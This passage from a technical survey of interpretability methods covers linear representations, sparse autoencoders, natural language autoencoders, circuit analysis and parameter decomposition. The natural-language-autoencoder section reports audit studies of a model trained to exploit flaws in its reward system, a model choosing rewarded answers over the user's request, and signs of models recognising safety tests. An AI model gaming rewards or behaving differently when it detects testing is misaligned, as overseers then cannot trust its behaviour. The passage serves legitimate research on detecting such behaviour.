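where E_old and E_new stand for the old and new symbols, and sⱼ is a learned scale for position j. The table shows how often the network then produced the intended sequence.

| Neurons in the network | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear subspace for each position | 0% | 0% | 1% | 18% | 91% | 100% |
| Linear subspace for each pair of neighbours | 1% | 1% | 54% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
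| Scale for each position | 83% | 87% | 89% | 91% | 95% | 94% |

The gap in the smallest networks is hard to attribute to a more flexible map, because with 64 neurons the scale-based method fits 2,176 numbers, about as many as the 2,016 that define a rotation. When the researchers prevented the scale from shrinking exponentially, accuracy fell to 21 per cent. The gap is also unlikely to be a failure of DAS, which succeeded on equally small networks that the researchers had trained without feeding each output back in as the next input. The tests differed in that the search for position subspaces changed about half of the symbols at once, while the scale-based test changed one. But the test for pairs also changed one symbol at a time, and it failed too.

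No set of separate subspaces, however large, gave control over the positions, so this result refutes more than the claim that features are one-dimensional. Its scope is narrow, though, because an onion representation suits a task in which the network needs the symbols in order, and the researchers note that it can't give access to them in arbitrary order. They suspect that transformers could learn such codes under pressure to save space, but didn't test this.

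### Circles and helices

The best-known counterexamples in language models are weaker. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) reported in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* that the days of the week and the months each lie around a circle, in calendar order, in the activations of GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. They found these circles by grouping similar directions from sparse autoencoders, which learn a dictionary of directions from a model's activations.

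"Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear" calls a feature irreducible if no rotation or shift splits it into parts that are statistically independent or that never occur together. Latitude and longitude may be reducible, because knowing a place's latitude barely helps predict its longitude. A feature whose values lie on a circle is irreducible, because each coordinate limits the other. Applying the definition to real activations required relaxing it so that irreducibility is a matter of degree.

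To find out whether models use the circles, they gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". The intervention had three steps:

1. Reduce the activations at the word "Monday" to their five main directions of variation, and fit a linear probe that places the seven days at equal angles on a circle.
2. Move the activation to another day's point on the circle.
3. Set everything outside the circle's plane to its average over the prompts, so that no backup copy of the original day can affect the answer.

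In early layers, this shifted the models' answers towards those for the new day almost as strongly as replacing the whole layer did. The researchers also moved Mistral's activation to points at many angles and distances from the centre, and concluded that the angle encodes the day.

The intervention shows that later layers can read the day from this plane, but not that they add days by rotating around it. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, cite work by Feucht and colleagues (2026) arguing that Llama handles such problems with ordinary base-10 addition. GPT-2 also has the circles, yet it answered only 8 of the 49 weekday questions correctly, barely better than guessing. A striking shape in the activations is therefore poor evidence of whether or how a model uses it.

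A circle also fits inside a plane, which is a linear subspace. A rotation that gives "day" two coordinates can swap the whole feature intact, but one that gives it a single coordinate can't. For example, copying the first coordinate of (0, 1) into (1, 0) gives (0, 0), the centre of the circle, which doesn't represent any day. Engels and colleagues agree that their features are linear in this sense and reject only the claim that features are one-dimensional.

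The same applies to helices. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) argue that language models use trigonometry to add, and *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* lists the spiral they found for numbers in GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3 8B as a counterexample. A simple helix places the number n at

(n, cos(2πn/10), sin(2πn/10)).

Numbers with the same last digit share an angle but differ in height along the axis. The curve fits in three dimensions, so a linear map can still isolate the number if it can use three coordinates.

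Given this distinction, two claims that seem to conflict can both be true if they use "linear" differently. Sutter and colleagues cite the circles and helices as strong evidence that networks encode some concepts non-linearly, while Geiger, Harding and Icard knew of no such case in a pretrained large language model. Circles and helices create a risk of choosing too few coordinates for a test like DAS, but they give no reason to let the test use non-linear maps.

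### Whether the points between two days mean anything

Some researchers treat such shapes as continuous surfaces, or manifolds, on which every point has a meaning. Engels and colleagues found that phrases such as "very early on Monday" shifted Mistral's activation slightly towards Sunday, and "very late" shifted it towards Tuesday. Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) drew a smooth curve through the seven days and found that a model's behaviour changed smoothly when they steered it along the curve at a late layer.

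Gupta and colleagues tested this interpretation, mainly in Llama-3.1-8B, and found that the apparent shape of the code depended on where they steered. When they steered at layer 2, the output changed little near each day and quickly between days. The smooth result appeared only when they steered close to the output, where changing the activation almost directly changes the scores for each word.

They also tested whether the gaps between days represent anything. Changing the time of day moved activations at most 6.3 degrees around the ring, and irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" moved them by similar amounts. Neighbouring days are at least 44 degrees apart. Steering halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally large push along a direction outside the ring changed it by between one and two hours. Uncertainty between two days didn't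 fill the gaps either, because it mostly moved activations towards the centre of the ring.

Gupta and colleagues conclude that the ring is better described as seven separate states. They acknowledge that weekdays are an unusually discrete concept and that other concepts, such as colours, might behave differently. Their steering results also depend partly on the idea that real activations lie where small changes have little effect, which researchers don't yet fully understand. But the experiments on time of day don't depend on that idea, and they show that a curve fitted through real activations can pass through regions the model doesn't use. An explanation that relies on such a curve therefore needs evidence about the points between those activations.

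### What a linear method cannot establish

Most evidence for linear encoding comes from methods that can find only linear encodings. A successful linear probe shows that a linear encoding of the feature exists. Researchers rarely report a failed probe as evidence of a non-linear encoding, because the feature may be absent or they may have probed the wrong layer. Networks could therefore have many non-linear features that nobody has looked for, even though researchers have found many linear ones.

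Conversely, success with a non-linear map doesn't show that the encoding is non-linear. In the networks with 1,024 neurons, the scale-based intervention of Csordás and colleagues worked 94 per cent of the time, even though interventions on linear subspaces worked every time. The researchers think that their method could imitate the linear code because the gates close in order along the sequence in both kinds of network.

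Researchers can get around this problem by comparing several narrow families of maps on the same network. In the small networks, the comparison is informative because each family could have failed, and two did. The gates then provided evidence that didn't come from fitting a map. In the large networks, both families did well, and the gates helped decide between them. Groups of neurons shut off sharply at different positions, which gave each symbol its own place. Researchers can only use such a comparison to choose among the families they think of trying.

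Another approach is to track how simple a map can be and still work at each stage of training. In the largest Pythia model that Sutter and colleagues studied, simpler maps worked later in training. This makes it more plausible that the network had learned to encode the variable linearly, but training may instead have produced the two unconnected directions that a parasite feature requires.

### What the next layer can read

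A better criterion may be whether the rest of the network can read the proposed code. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) distinguishes linear representation from linear accessibility, which researchers often conflate. A representation is linear if each feature adds its own vector to the activation, and linearly accessible if a linear function can recover each feature. In the onion code, the memory is roughly a sum of one vector per symbol and position, so it is linear, but it is not linearly accessible because a linear probe can't recover the symbols.

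In a transformer, attention and MLPs start by applying linear functions to a rescaled copy of the activation, so the next block can use a linearly accessible feature immediately. This makes it useful for a network to have linearly accessible features. The same paper proves that the number of such features can grow exponentially with the number of neurons, so a network can have many of them without needing many neurons.

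However, an MLP can also compute non-linear functions of its input, so a feature isn't necessarily linear just because the next layer can read it. Reading a feature may also take several steps. In the networks with 64 neurons, neither a linear probe nor a small MLP could decode the whole sequence at once. The networks recovered it one symbol at a time, taking each symbol back in as input and removing it from memory before producing the next. We should therefore ask what the network's own later computation can read, over as many steps as it takes.

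The criterion counts against some false matches when applied to that computation. One is the carry match that Sutter and colleagues found in Llama-3.1-8B, where the map had to push activations beyond their usual values to change the answer. A researcher using the criterion has to check the response at the values that inputs normally produce and allow for other copies of the feature.

### One encoding or many

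The available evidence doesn't support a single account of how all networks encode features. Within one model, the relation between a country and its capital can have a linear form while the relation between a company and its chief executive does not. Merullo and colleagues (2025) link this difference to how often the two related terms appear together in the training data. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) reports that when a model's answers change during a conversation, its linear representations of questions on that topic can flip. This can happen even when researchers replay a fictional conversation, so a probe fitted on isolated questions may give misleading results later in a conversation.

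By contrast, according to a theorem described in *Beyond the Black Box*, models that give identical output probabilities either all have a given linear property or all lack it, under certain conditions. Linearity would then be partly a consequence of what a model predicts. But the theorem requires equivalent outputs, and models that perform similarly can still encode information differently. The recurrent networks with 64 and 1,024 neurons repeated 97 and 100 per cent of sequences correctly, respectively, but stored them differently.

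It is still reasonable to start by assuming that large language models encode features in linear subspaces, since even circular and helical features lie within them. Researchers still need to test this assumption for each variable, in the layer and on the inputs that the explanation covers.

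## Sparse autoencoders and other ways of finding features without a hypothesis

Distributed alignment search fits its map to the predictions of the algorithm under test. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) have the advantage of learning from activations alone, before anyone has proposed an algorithm, so their training can't favour one explanation over another. But SAEs are built on their own assumptions about encoding, and researchers reintroduce hypotheses when they label the features or choose among them.

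### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. The method rests on the superposition hypothesis, which holds that networks represent more features than they have neurons by giving them overlapping directions and using only a few at a time. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, describe the standard version. For an activation x, an encoder computes a list of coefficients z, and a decoder uses them to build a reconstruction x̂:

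z = ReLU(Wx + b), x̂ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ + c.

The vectors d₁ to dₘ are the dictionary. Training adjusts them, along with the matrix W and the vectors b and c, to minimise the average of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ).

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises large coefficients, which pushes most of them to zero, and λ sets the balance between the two. The directions usually have a fixed length of 1. Otherwise, training could lower the penalty just by making the directions longer and the coefficients smaller.

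Take a layer with two neurons, the activation x = (1.2, 1.6), and a dictionary of three directions: d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1) and d₃ = (0.6, 0.8). The encoder measures how far x extends along each direction, which gives 1.2, 1.6 and 2, and then adds biases of −1.7, −1.7 and −0.1. ReLU sets the first two results to zero, so z = (0, 0, 1.9). With c = 0, the reconstruction is (1.14, 1.52) and the squared error is 0.06² + 0.08² = 0.01. If λ is 0.1, the loss is 0.01 + 0.19 = 0.20. Reconstructing x exactly as 1.2d₁ + 1.6d₂ would give a higher loss of 0.28, all of it from the penalty.

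Training therefore pushes the autoencoder towards the single direction d₃, which is correct if d₃ is one of the network's features. But it would do the same if the network had built this activation from two separate features, d₁ and d₂.

### The assumptions about encoding

The equations assume that every feature is a direction, so a feature with a curved shape, such as the circle of weekdays, is spread over several dictionary entries. They also assume that features add up, so they don't account for a feature that changes how another one is encoded. The penalty assumes that few features are active at once, and it tends to merge features that usually occur together. The researcher also chooses the size of the dictionary. If it is too small, the SAE merges features or leaves some out, and if it is too large, the SAE can split one feature into several.

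Different SAE designs add further assumptions. Some replace the penalty with a rule that keeps only the k largest coefficients (TopK), while others give each entry a threshold to exceed (JumpReLU). *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur et al., 2025) argues that each design favours features with a particular geometry. The choice of design therefore partly determines which features can appear. With ReLU, for example, an entry is active on one side of a flat boundary in the activation space, which suits a feature that such a boundary separates from everything else. With TopK, whether an entry is active also depends on how strongly other entries respond.

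### Whether the dictionary belongs to the network

Korznikov and colleagues tested SAEs on artificial activations whose true features they knew. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and built each activation by adding about 20 of them. They also gave the SAEs the correct dictionary size and number of active features, so all four assumptions held by construction.

When every feature was equally common, three of the four SAE designs explained about 67 per cent of the variance in the activations but found almost none of the features. BatchTopK, for example, closely matched only 3 of the 3,200 directions. The fourth design, TopK, found 99.9 per cent of the features. When some features were much rarer than others, as researchers expect in real networks, all four designs explained 71 per cent of the variance. TopK found 43 per cent of the features and the others found 7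 to 9 per cent, nearly all of them among the most common. The experiment shows that an SAE can reconstruct activations fairly well from the wrong dictionary, although its artificial features occurred independently of one another, unlike those in real networks.

Nobody knows the right dictionary for a language model, so researchers compare SAEs with one another. Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs on the same data, changing only the random initialization, and found that they learned different features. If two dictionaries of the same size differ, they can't both be the complete list of the network's features. An entry that appears in both is a better candidate for a real feature, although both SAEs could make the same mistake because they share a design and training data.

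According to Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Leask and colleagues (2025) inserted dictionary entries from a larger SAE into a smaller one and found that about a third of the larger SAE's features were missing from the smaller one. Other features of the larger SAE were combinations of features in the smaller one, so neither dictionary clearly contained the basic units.

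The penalty depends on the choice of directions. In the example above, describing x exactly along d₁ and d₂ gives a penalty of 0.28, while rotating the axes so that one lies along d₃ lowers it to 0.20. Lin and Liu therefore go too far in suggesting that, if there is no standard dictionary, the choice of directions is arbitrary up to rotation. The comparisons do refute the claim that an SAE of whatever size the researcher happened to choose has recovered the network's own set of features, but they don't settle whether many of the SAE's dictionary entries are real features.

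### What a good label shows

A trained SAE produces unlabeled directions. To label one, researchers usually give a language model the texts that activate it most strongly and ask for a description. A language model then uses the description to predict which other texts activate the direction. The label is falsifiable because these predictions can fail, but it is a claim only about when the direction is active. Šekrst and Geld point out that this test can't distinguish a label that describes what a direction does from one that describes something correlated with it.

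In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran this procedure on trained Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of those models whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. They also included a control that gave each word a new random vector every time it appeared. For each SAE, they labelled 100 entries and tested whether a language model could use the labels to pick out the words that activated each entry.

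In the larger models, labels for the random networks scored about as well as labels for the trained one, while the control scored near chance. The gap between trained and random was wider in the smallest models. A random network can do well on this test because it still treats each word consistently, so an entry that responds to only one word gets an accurate label. Heap and colleagues found that entries in random networks usually responded to one or a few different words, at every depth. In the trained networks, entries became less tied to single words in later layers.

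The labels of random networks can therefore be correct, but since they also score highly, a good label is not enough to infer that a network learned a computation. Heap and colleagues say that their result concerns average scores, and that SAEs may capture more from trained networks than from random ones. They also cite an earlier study of chess models in which SAEs extracted considerably more structure from the trained networks.

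### Dictionaries with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues kept the language model intact and randomised the SAE. They trained SAEs with 73,728 entries on a layer of Gemma-2-2B, and in some of them they froze either the decoder or the encoder at random values. In a milder version, training could adjust each dictionary direction as long as its cosine similarity to a random starting direction stayed at 0.8 or above. The table gives their main results. Its rows come from different SAE designs and sparsity levels, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful. A dash means the paper's main text gives no figure for that combination.

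| Test | Fully trained | Decoder near random start | Random decoder | Random encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Accuracy of labels | 0.90 | 0.88 | – | – |
| Detecting a concept from one entry | 0.70 | – | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Editing a fact | 0.72–0.74 | up to 0.78 | 0.57–0.62 | 0.63 |

According to the paper's abstract, the baselines match fully trained SAEs, but the closest matches mostly come from the milder version, which leaves a lot of room for learning. In a space with 2,304 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions is typically about 0.02, so a direction that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its random start can still reach about 0.6 with almost any feature. The encoder also learned freely in both decoder baselines, and it determines when an entry is active, which is what a label describes. The completely random decoder is a stricter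 comparison, and it did clearly worse at reconstruction and editing.

It did equally well at detecting concepts such as sentiment. Korznikov and colleagues attribute this to the size of the dictionary. With tens of thousands of entries, almost any concept will correlate with some entry by chance, and the test uses the entry with the strongest correlation.

The editing test has a similar weakness. To change "Paris is in France" to "Paris is in Japan", the researchers copy some of the SAE's coefficients from "Tokyo" to "Paris". The edit succeeds if the country changes and other facts, such as the language people speak in Paris, stay the same. The researchers train a mask to decide which coefficients to copy. This mask is fitted to a hypothesis, even though the SAE learned its dictionary without one, and the dictionary and mask together act as an alignment map. When random directions replace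 the learned dictionary, the score is about 0.6, which suggests how much a fitted mask can achieve on its own.

### Useful without being unique

Defenders of SAEs can reply that a dictionary can be useful without being unique. Chemists and cooks classify the same ingredients differently, and both classifications work for their purposes. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not a verdict on the method.

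SAEs have a mixed record of usefulness. Lee and colleagues cite Sieve, a set of SAEs for computer code. Researchers used its features to improve a model's performance on problems with regular expressions (patterns for searching text). But the same intervention often works on some inputs and fails on others, and in one case a feature for refusing requests, found with chat data, did not carry over to ordinary web text. These failures are evidence against relying on a particular feature, but they can't show that SAEs are useless in general.

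Whether the reply defends an explanation's faithfulness depends on the kind of claim being made. For example, anyone can test on the original network whether suppressing one particular direction stops the model from mentioning Texas, regardless of whether another SAE would have found the same direction. The Dallas experiment tested a claim of this kind.

To say "the model first works out the state, then uses it to find the capital" is also to claim that the state is a step in the computation. Suppose a second SAE has no entry for Texas, but divides the same activity between an entry for southern states and an entry for the oil industry. An explanation built from these entries would have different steps, and if both dictionaries allowed successful edits, that success would not show which steps the network takes. An SAE can therefore suggest variables for an explanation, but other evidence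 is needed to show that the network uses them.

### Natural language autoencoders

A newer method replaces the dictionary with ordinary English. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built it at Anthropic from two modified copies of the language model they wanted to study. The first, the verbaliser, receives an activation in place of a word and writes a short description. The second, the reconstructor, reads only the description and tries to reproduce the activation. If V is the verbaliser and R the reconstructor, training minimises the average of

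‖h − R(V(h))‖².

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. During training, the verbaliser samples several descriptions of an activation and becomes more likely to write those that lead to better reconstructions.

When the researchers started from unmodified copies of the model, the verbaliser wrote nonsense. They therefore had another model, Claude Opus 4.5, read passages of text and guess what a language model might be "thinking about" at the end of each, and trained both copies on these guesses first. A further penalty keeps the verbaliser's writing close to that starting style. After training on the guesses, the reconstructions explained 30 to 40 per cent of the variance in the activations. Full training raised this to between 60 and 80 per cent.

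A natural language autoencoder (NLA) assumes almost nothing about the geometry of features. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that it may be able to read information stored non-linearly, which SAEs and linear probes can miss. An NLA does assume that the relevant information can be put into words, and that the words mean what a reader takes them to mean.

There is good evidence that the descriptions carry information from the activations and that the verbaliser doesn't merely reconstruct the text the model was reading. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested this with three models, each trained to conceal a different word. All three read identical text, and the verbaliser had been trained only on the original model. Its descriptions still gave a different answer for each model, and those differences could only have come from the activations.

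NLAs have also led researchers to explanations that turned out to be right. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The NLA's descriptions mentioned Russian long before the model wrote any, which led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to suspect faulty training data. They then found training examples that paired an English translation of a question with the original foreign-language answer.

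In another test, an automated auditor had to find out why a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 behaved strangely. Researchers had trained the model on invented documents about flaws in the system that scores a model's answers, and then trained it to exploit those flaws. An auditor with an NLA could discover this without seeing the training data, while SAEs did not reliably help. However, the NLA started as a copy of the model under investigation, so its weights already contained traces of the documents. The result shows that the method is useful, but some of the relevant words may have come from the NLA's weights rather than from the activation it was describing.

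### Identifying an activation without explaining it

The descriptions also contain many false statements. If a text is about Korean history, for example, an NLA may name a Korean king whom the text never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that deleting true claims from a description damaged the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to identify individual false claims. They also found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training.

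Šekrst and Geld argue that good reconstruction cannot guarantee a true explanation. They imagine a description that gives the kind of word the state responds to, such as "sorry", and then claims that the model is choosing to break bad news gently. The reconstructor may be able to locate the activation from the first part alone. If so, deleting the second part, or replacing it with the claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would change the score only as far as it changed the reconstructed vector. A description can therefore identify an activation and still be wrong about what the activation does. An early experiment by Chalnev, who independently developed a similar method, fits this argument. According to *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), his descriptions picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7 per cent of the time,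 but simple linear probes were better at classifying the same activations.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did test some descriptions by intervention. When Opus 4.6 was about to end a rhyme with "rabbit", they changed the description to mention a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the two vectors to the model's activation. The model then switched to the new rhyme about half the time. In a second experiment, the model was told that even numbers would earn a reward, and it gave even numbers although the user asked for an odd one. Changing "rewarded" to "penalised" in the description made it give odd numbers more often.

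Šekrst and Geld reply that the evidence in these cases came from the intervention, and that the reconstruction score would have been the same without it. They also offer a weaker reading of the second result, that the added vector carries the content of the edit, so the model may respond much as it would if told in a sentence that even numbers are penalised. As with other steering experiments, a successful edit doesn't show that the original activation played the role given in the description.

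In a stricter version of the rabbit experiment, the researchers replaced the whole activation with one reconstructed from the edited description. This had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it consistently produced the new rhyme in Haiku 3.5, where earlier work had located the layer that plans the rhyme.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise treating descriptions as hypotheses and checking them by other means. Šekrst and Geld object that these checks are missing where people most want to use the method. For example, NLA descriptions often suggest that a model has recognised a safety test even when its output doesn't mention one. Consistent with this, steering the model towards awareness of being tested makes such descriptions more common, and making the test more realistic tends to make them less common. But an activation that only recorded how artificial the prompt looked would change in the same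 way, and there is no independent record of how the model interpreted the situation.

### A language model as the map

An unrestricted alignment map can make a wrong algorithm fit because it can compensate for whatever the algorithm gets wrong. A verbaliser and a reconstructor can do something similar for each other. Let π be any reversible rewriting of texts, such as one that swaps descriptions of recipes with descriptions of dogs. Replace the verbaliser with V′(h) = π(V(h)) and the reconstructor with R′(t) = R(π⁻¹(t)). Then

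R′(V′(h)) = R(π⁻¹(π(V(h)))) = R(V(h)).

Every reconstruction is exactly as good as before, but activations from recipes are now paired with descriptions of dogs. The reconstruction score alone therefore can't support any particular reading of the text. The words are tied to their usual meanings by the first stage of training on Claude's guesses and the penalty for departing from the style of those guesses.

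A forum post, *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, tried to produce such a mismatch in practice. It trained NLAs on the small model Qwen2.5-7B, changing only the guesses used in the first stage. In one version, Claude was instructed to make every statement about the text false. The resulting NLA explained 68 per cent of the variance, against 70 per cent for the normal one, even though a judge rated 99.3 per cent of its claims as implausible given the text.

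This is weaker evidence than it seems, because only 7.6 per cent of the normal NLA's claims were plausible either. Both NLAs also tended to quote the last word of the text correctly, which may be enough for most of the reconstruction. An NLA whose starting guesses described only the end of the text explained 67 per cent of the variance. NLAs for larger models make plausible claims more often. The post reports that in Anthropic's NLA for Opus 4.6, 64 per cent of claims about a text's theme were plausible, but only 24 per cent of those about details.

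In another version, each of Claude's guesses included an added sentence saying that Carthage must be destroyed. The sentence disappeared completely within the first 100 of 780 training steps, probably because descriptions have a length limit and a sentence that never changes wastes space. So reconstruction discourages useless statements, but a false statement that varies with the activation can still help the reconstructor.

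Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes by paraphrasing descriptions, reordering them and translating them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so the reconstructor doesn't depend much on exact wording. But a code that consistently uses one topic to stand for another would survive translation, so these checks can't rule out a description that is systematically false.

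NLAs therefore have a version of the over-flexible map problem. Their training doesn't aim at any particular algorithm, which makes it harder for a researcher to get an answer chosen in advance, and readers can check many claims against the text. But claims about what an activation does can't be checked this way, and a fluent language model can produce them whether or not the activation contains anything that corresponds to them.

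## Explanations that use no learned feature map: circuits, weights and proofs

Alignment maps, SAEs and natural language autoencoders all depend on a learned translation of activations. Some researchers avoid fitting one. They instead look for the components of the network that perform a task, split its weights into simpler parts, or use the weights to prove a lower bound on its accuracy.

### The GPT-2 circuit

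*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) describes the classic example of a circuit. The circuit is meant to explain how GPT-2 Small does indirect object identification, for example how it completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". It contains 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, which are components that move information from earlier words to later ones.

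The proposed algorithm finds the names in the sentence, discards any name that occurs twice and outputs the one that is left. Three main groups of heads carry it out. Duplicate token heads detect that "John" has already appeared. S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, John) move this information to the end of the sentence. This steers the name mover heads away from "John", so they attend to the other earlier name and copy it to the output.

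Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output using path patching, a form of activation patching that changes a head's effect only along chosen connections. They first replaced each head's direct contribution to the output with its value on a sentence containing three unrelated names, while keeping the other heads at their original values. For three late heads, this sharply reduced the model's preference for "Mary". They then looked for the heads that determine where those three attend, and continued back through the model in the same way.

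They also tested their labels for the heads. If the three late heads copy names, feeding one of them a name should raise that name's score in the output. The name was among the top five candidates more than 95 per cent of the time, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

To score a circuit C, Wang and colleagues ablated every head outside it and measured F(C), the average lead of the right name over the wrong one. They measured the lead in logits, the scores that the model converts into probabilities. For the whole model M, the lead was 3.56. They then applied three criteria:

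- **Faithfulness:** |F(M) − F(C)| should be small, so that the circuit does the task about as well as the model.
- **Completeness:** |F(C without K) − F(M without K)| should be small for every set K of the circuit's heads, so that the circuit and the model respond alike to damage.
- **Minimality:** for every head in the circuit, there should be some set K such that removing the head as well as K changes the circuit's score.

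Faithfulness here concerns only behaviour, so a circuit can be faithful while leaving out much of the mechanism. For example, a circuit containing just one of two redundant components is fully faithful. The completeness test detects the omission, because when that component is removed from both the circuit and the model, the circuit can no longer do the task while the model still can.

The 26 heads scored within 0.46 of the full model, achieving 87 per cent of its performance. However, all the MLPs stayed in place during the test, and the model cannot do the task if all the MLPs after the first layer are removed. The score therefore doesn't show that the heads are sufficient by themselves.

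The circuit looked complete when Wang and colleagues removed random sets of heads or whole groups. But when they built the sets one head at a time, choosing each head to make the mismatch as large as possible, the mismatch reached 3.09 logits, almost as large as the model's lead. In the minimality test, every head made a difference of at least 1 per cent of the model's lead. This is a low bar, because 1 per cent is less than 0.04 logits and the researchers could choose a different K for each head.

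Faithfulness alone is a poor guide, as a comparison with a simpler circuit shows. The simpler circuit omitted the backup heads, which take over when the name movers fail, and the heads that push against the right answer. Yet it differed from the model by only 0.1, making it more faithful than the fuller circuit. Removing random sets or whole groups of heads showed that the simpler circuit was incomplete, but the targeted search found similarly large mismatches in both circuits.

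Lin and Liu criticise the paper for never stating its assumption that the circuit accounts for all the causal pathways. This is a little unfair, because the completeness test addresses that assumption, and Wang and colleagues reported that the circuit failed the hardest version of that test. The failure refutes the claim that these heads and their interactions fully account for how the model does the task, but not the narrower claim that the name movers copy names.

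### What replaces an ablated component

A circuit's score also depends on what the researcher puts in place of the missing components. Suppose a model's lead for the right name is

ReLU(a + b − 4),

where component a outputs 4 on every prompt and component b outputs 3 when it recognises the right name. The full model's lead is 3. If the proposed circuit contains only b, replacing a with its average leaves the lead at 3, so the circuit scores 100 per cent. Replacing a with zero gives ReLU(−1) = 0, so the same circuit scores nothing. Neither score is a mistake. Replacing a component with its average tests whether its variation matters, while replacing it with zero also removes whatever constant contribution the rest of the network relies on.

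Wang and colleagues found that replacing activations with zeros gave noisy results, so they replaced them with averages. They averaged over sentences with three different names, which kept the grammar the same but removed the information that a name is repeated. The task's own sentences always repeat a name, so averaging over them would have preserved that information, and a circuit could then have done well without the heads that detect the duplicate.

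*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) cites later work in which minor experimental choices led to different circuits. A faithfulness score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the ablation method and the sentences used. It also needs a standard of comparison, because a score of 87 per cent would mean little if many random sets of 26 heads did as well. Shi and colleagues (2024) developed formal hypothesis tests for circuits, which *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes as the closest existing version of the statistical testing it recommends. Such a test specifies in advance what a circuit must outperform and how likely the circuit would be to pass by chance.

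*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) replaces sampled tests with proofs. It joins a network and its circuit into one larger network, then uses verification software to prove properties of the pair. The proofs can cover every input in a continuous region, such as all slight alterations of an image. They can also cover every replacement value in a specified range, so that the guarantee doesn't depend on one choice of ablation value. In the experiments, infinitesimal changes broke the faithfulness of circuits found by sampling.

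These experiments used vision networks that are standard in verification research, not language models. A guarantee holds only for the region and range the researcher specifies, and a second circuit could satisfy it too. But a single input or replacement value within those limits would refute the claim if it broke the match, so the claim is much stricter than one about average performance.

### Heads as an encoding assumption

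Patching a whole attention head requires no fitted alignment map and no assumption about how the head's output encodes information, because the patch replaces the entire output. But explaining a network as a circuit of heads assumes that the network divides its work among heads roughly as the algorithm divides the task into steps. This is a coarse version of the privileged bases hypothesis, with heads instead of neurons as the natural units.

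This assumption can hide separate signals within a head's output. The S-inhibition heads send two signals, one identifying the repeated name and the other giving its position, so replacing a head's whole output changes both. Wang and colleagues separated them using inputs that changed one signal but not the other, and found that position mattered more. Carefully chosen inputs can therefore partly replace an alignment map, provided that the researcher thinks of the right distinction and can write sentences that isolate it.

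The circuit also led to the prediction that repeating both names would confuse the model, since it appears to rely on detecting duplicates. When Wang and colleagues inserted "Mary had a good day" before the final sentence, the model preferred the wrong name 23.4 per cent of the time, up from 0.7 per cent. Inserting a sentence about John instead gave 0.4 per cent, so the extra sentence alone didn't cause the errors. This supports the claim about duplicates but not the full list of heads, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that someone could have found these examples without the circuit.

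### Splitting the weights

Parameter decomposition looks for a network's mechanisms in its weights and doesn't require the mechanisms to coincide with heads or neurons. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) proposed splitting the weights into parts that add up to the original weights. Each part should be as simple as possible, and the network should need as few parts as possible for any one input.

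A layer with two inputs shows how this works. Suppose its weights turn (x₁, x₂) into (2x₁ + x₂, x₁ + 2x₂). There are many ways to split this calculation into two simple parts, including these:

| Split | Part 1 | Part 2 |
|---|---|---|
| By input | x₁ × (2, 1) | x₂ × (1, 2) |
| By sum and difference | (x₁ + x₂) × (1.5, 1.5) | (x₁ − x₂) × (0.5, −0.5) |

Both splits reproduce the weights exactly. If the layer receives only (1, 0) or (0, 1), the split by input needs just one part at a time, while the other split always needs both. If it receives only (1, 1) or (1, −1), the reverse is true. The preferred decomposition therefore depends on the inputs as well as the weights.

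Braun and colleagues use "faithfulness" to mean that the parts add up to the original weights. This is much weaker than describing the network's computation, since both splits in the table satisfy it. Identifying the mechanisms therefore depends on the other two conditions.

Braun and colleagues' method, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), estimates how much each part matters for an input, keeps only the most important ones, and trains them to give the same output as the whole network. It also penalises parts that span many layers or many directions. They tested it on toy networks whose mechanisms they thought they knew. In one network, which stored 40 features in 10 dimensions, the parts APD found pointed in almost exactly the right directions (average cosine similarity 0.996) but were about 6 per cent too small. In another, APD separated 100 functions that shared 50 neurons,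 but some parts also contained traces of a second function. These errors were more common when the functions were spread over two layers.

APD is impractical for large networks because every part takes up as much memory as the original network. It also works only for a narrow range of settings, including the number of parts to keep, which a researcher wouldn't know in advance for a real model. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, therefore split each weight matrix W into simpler pieces,

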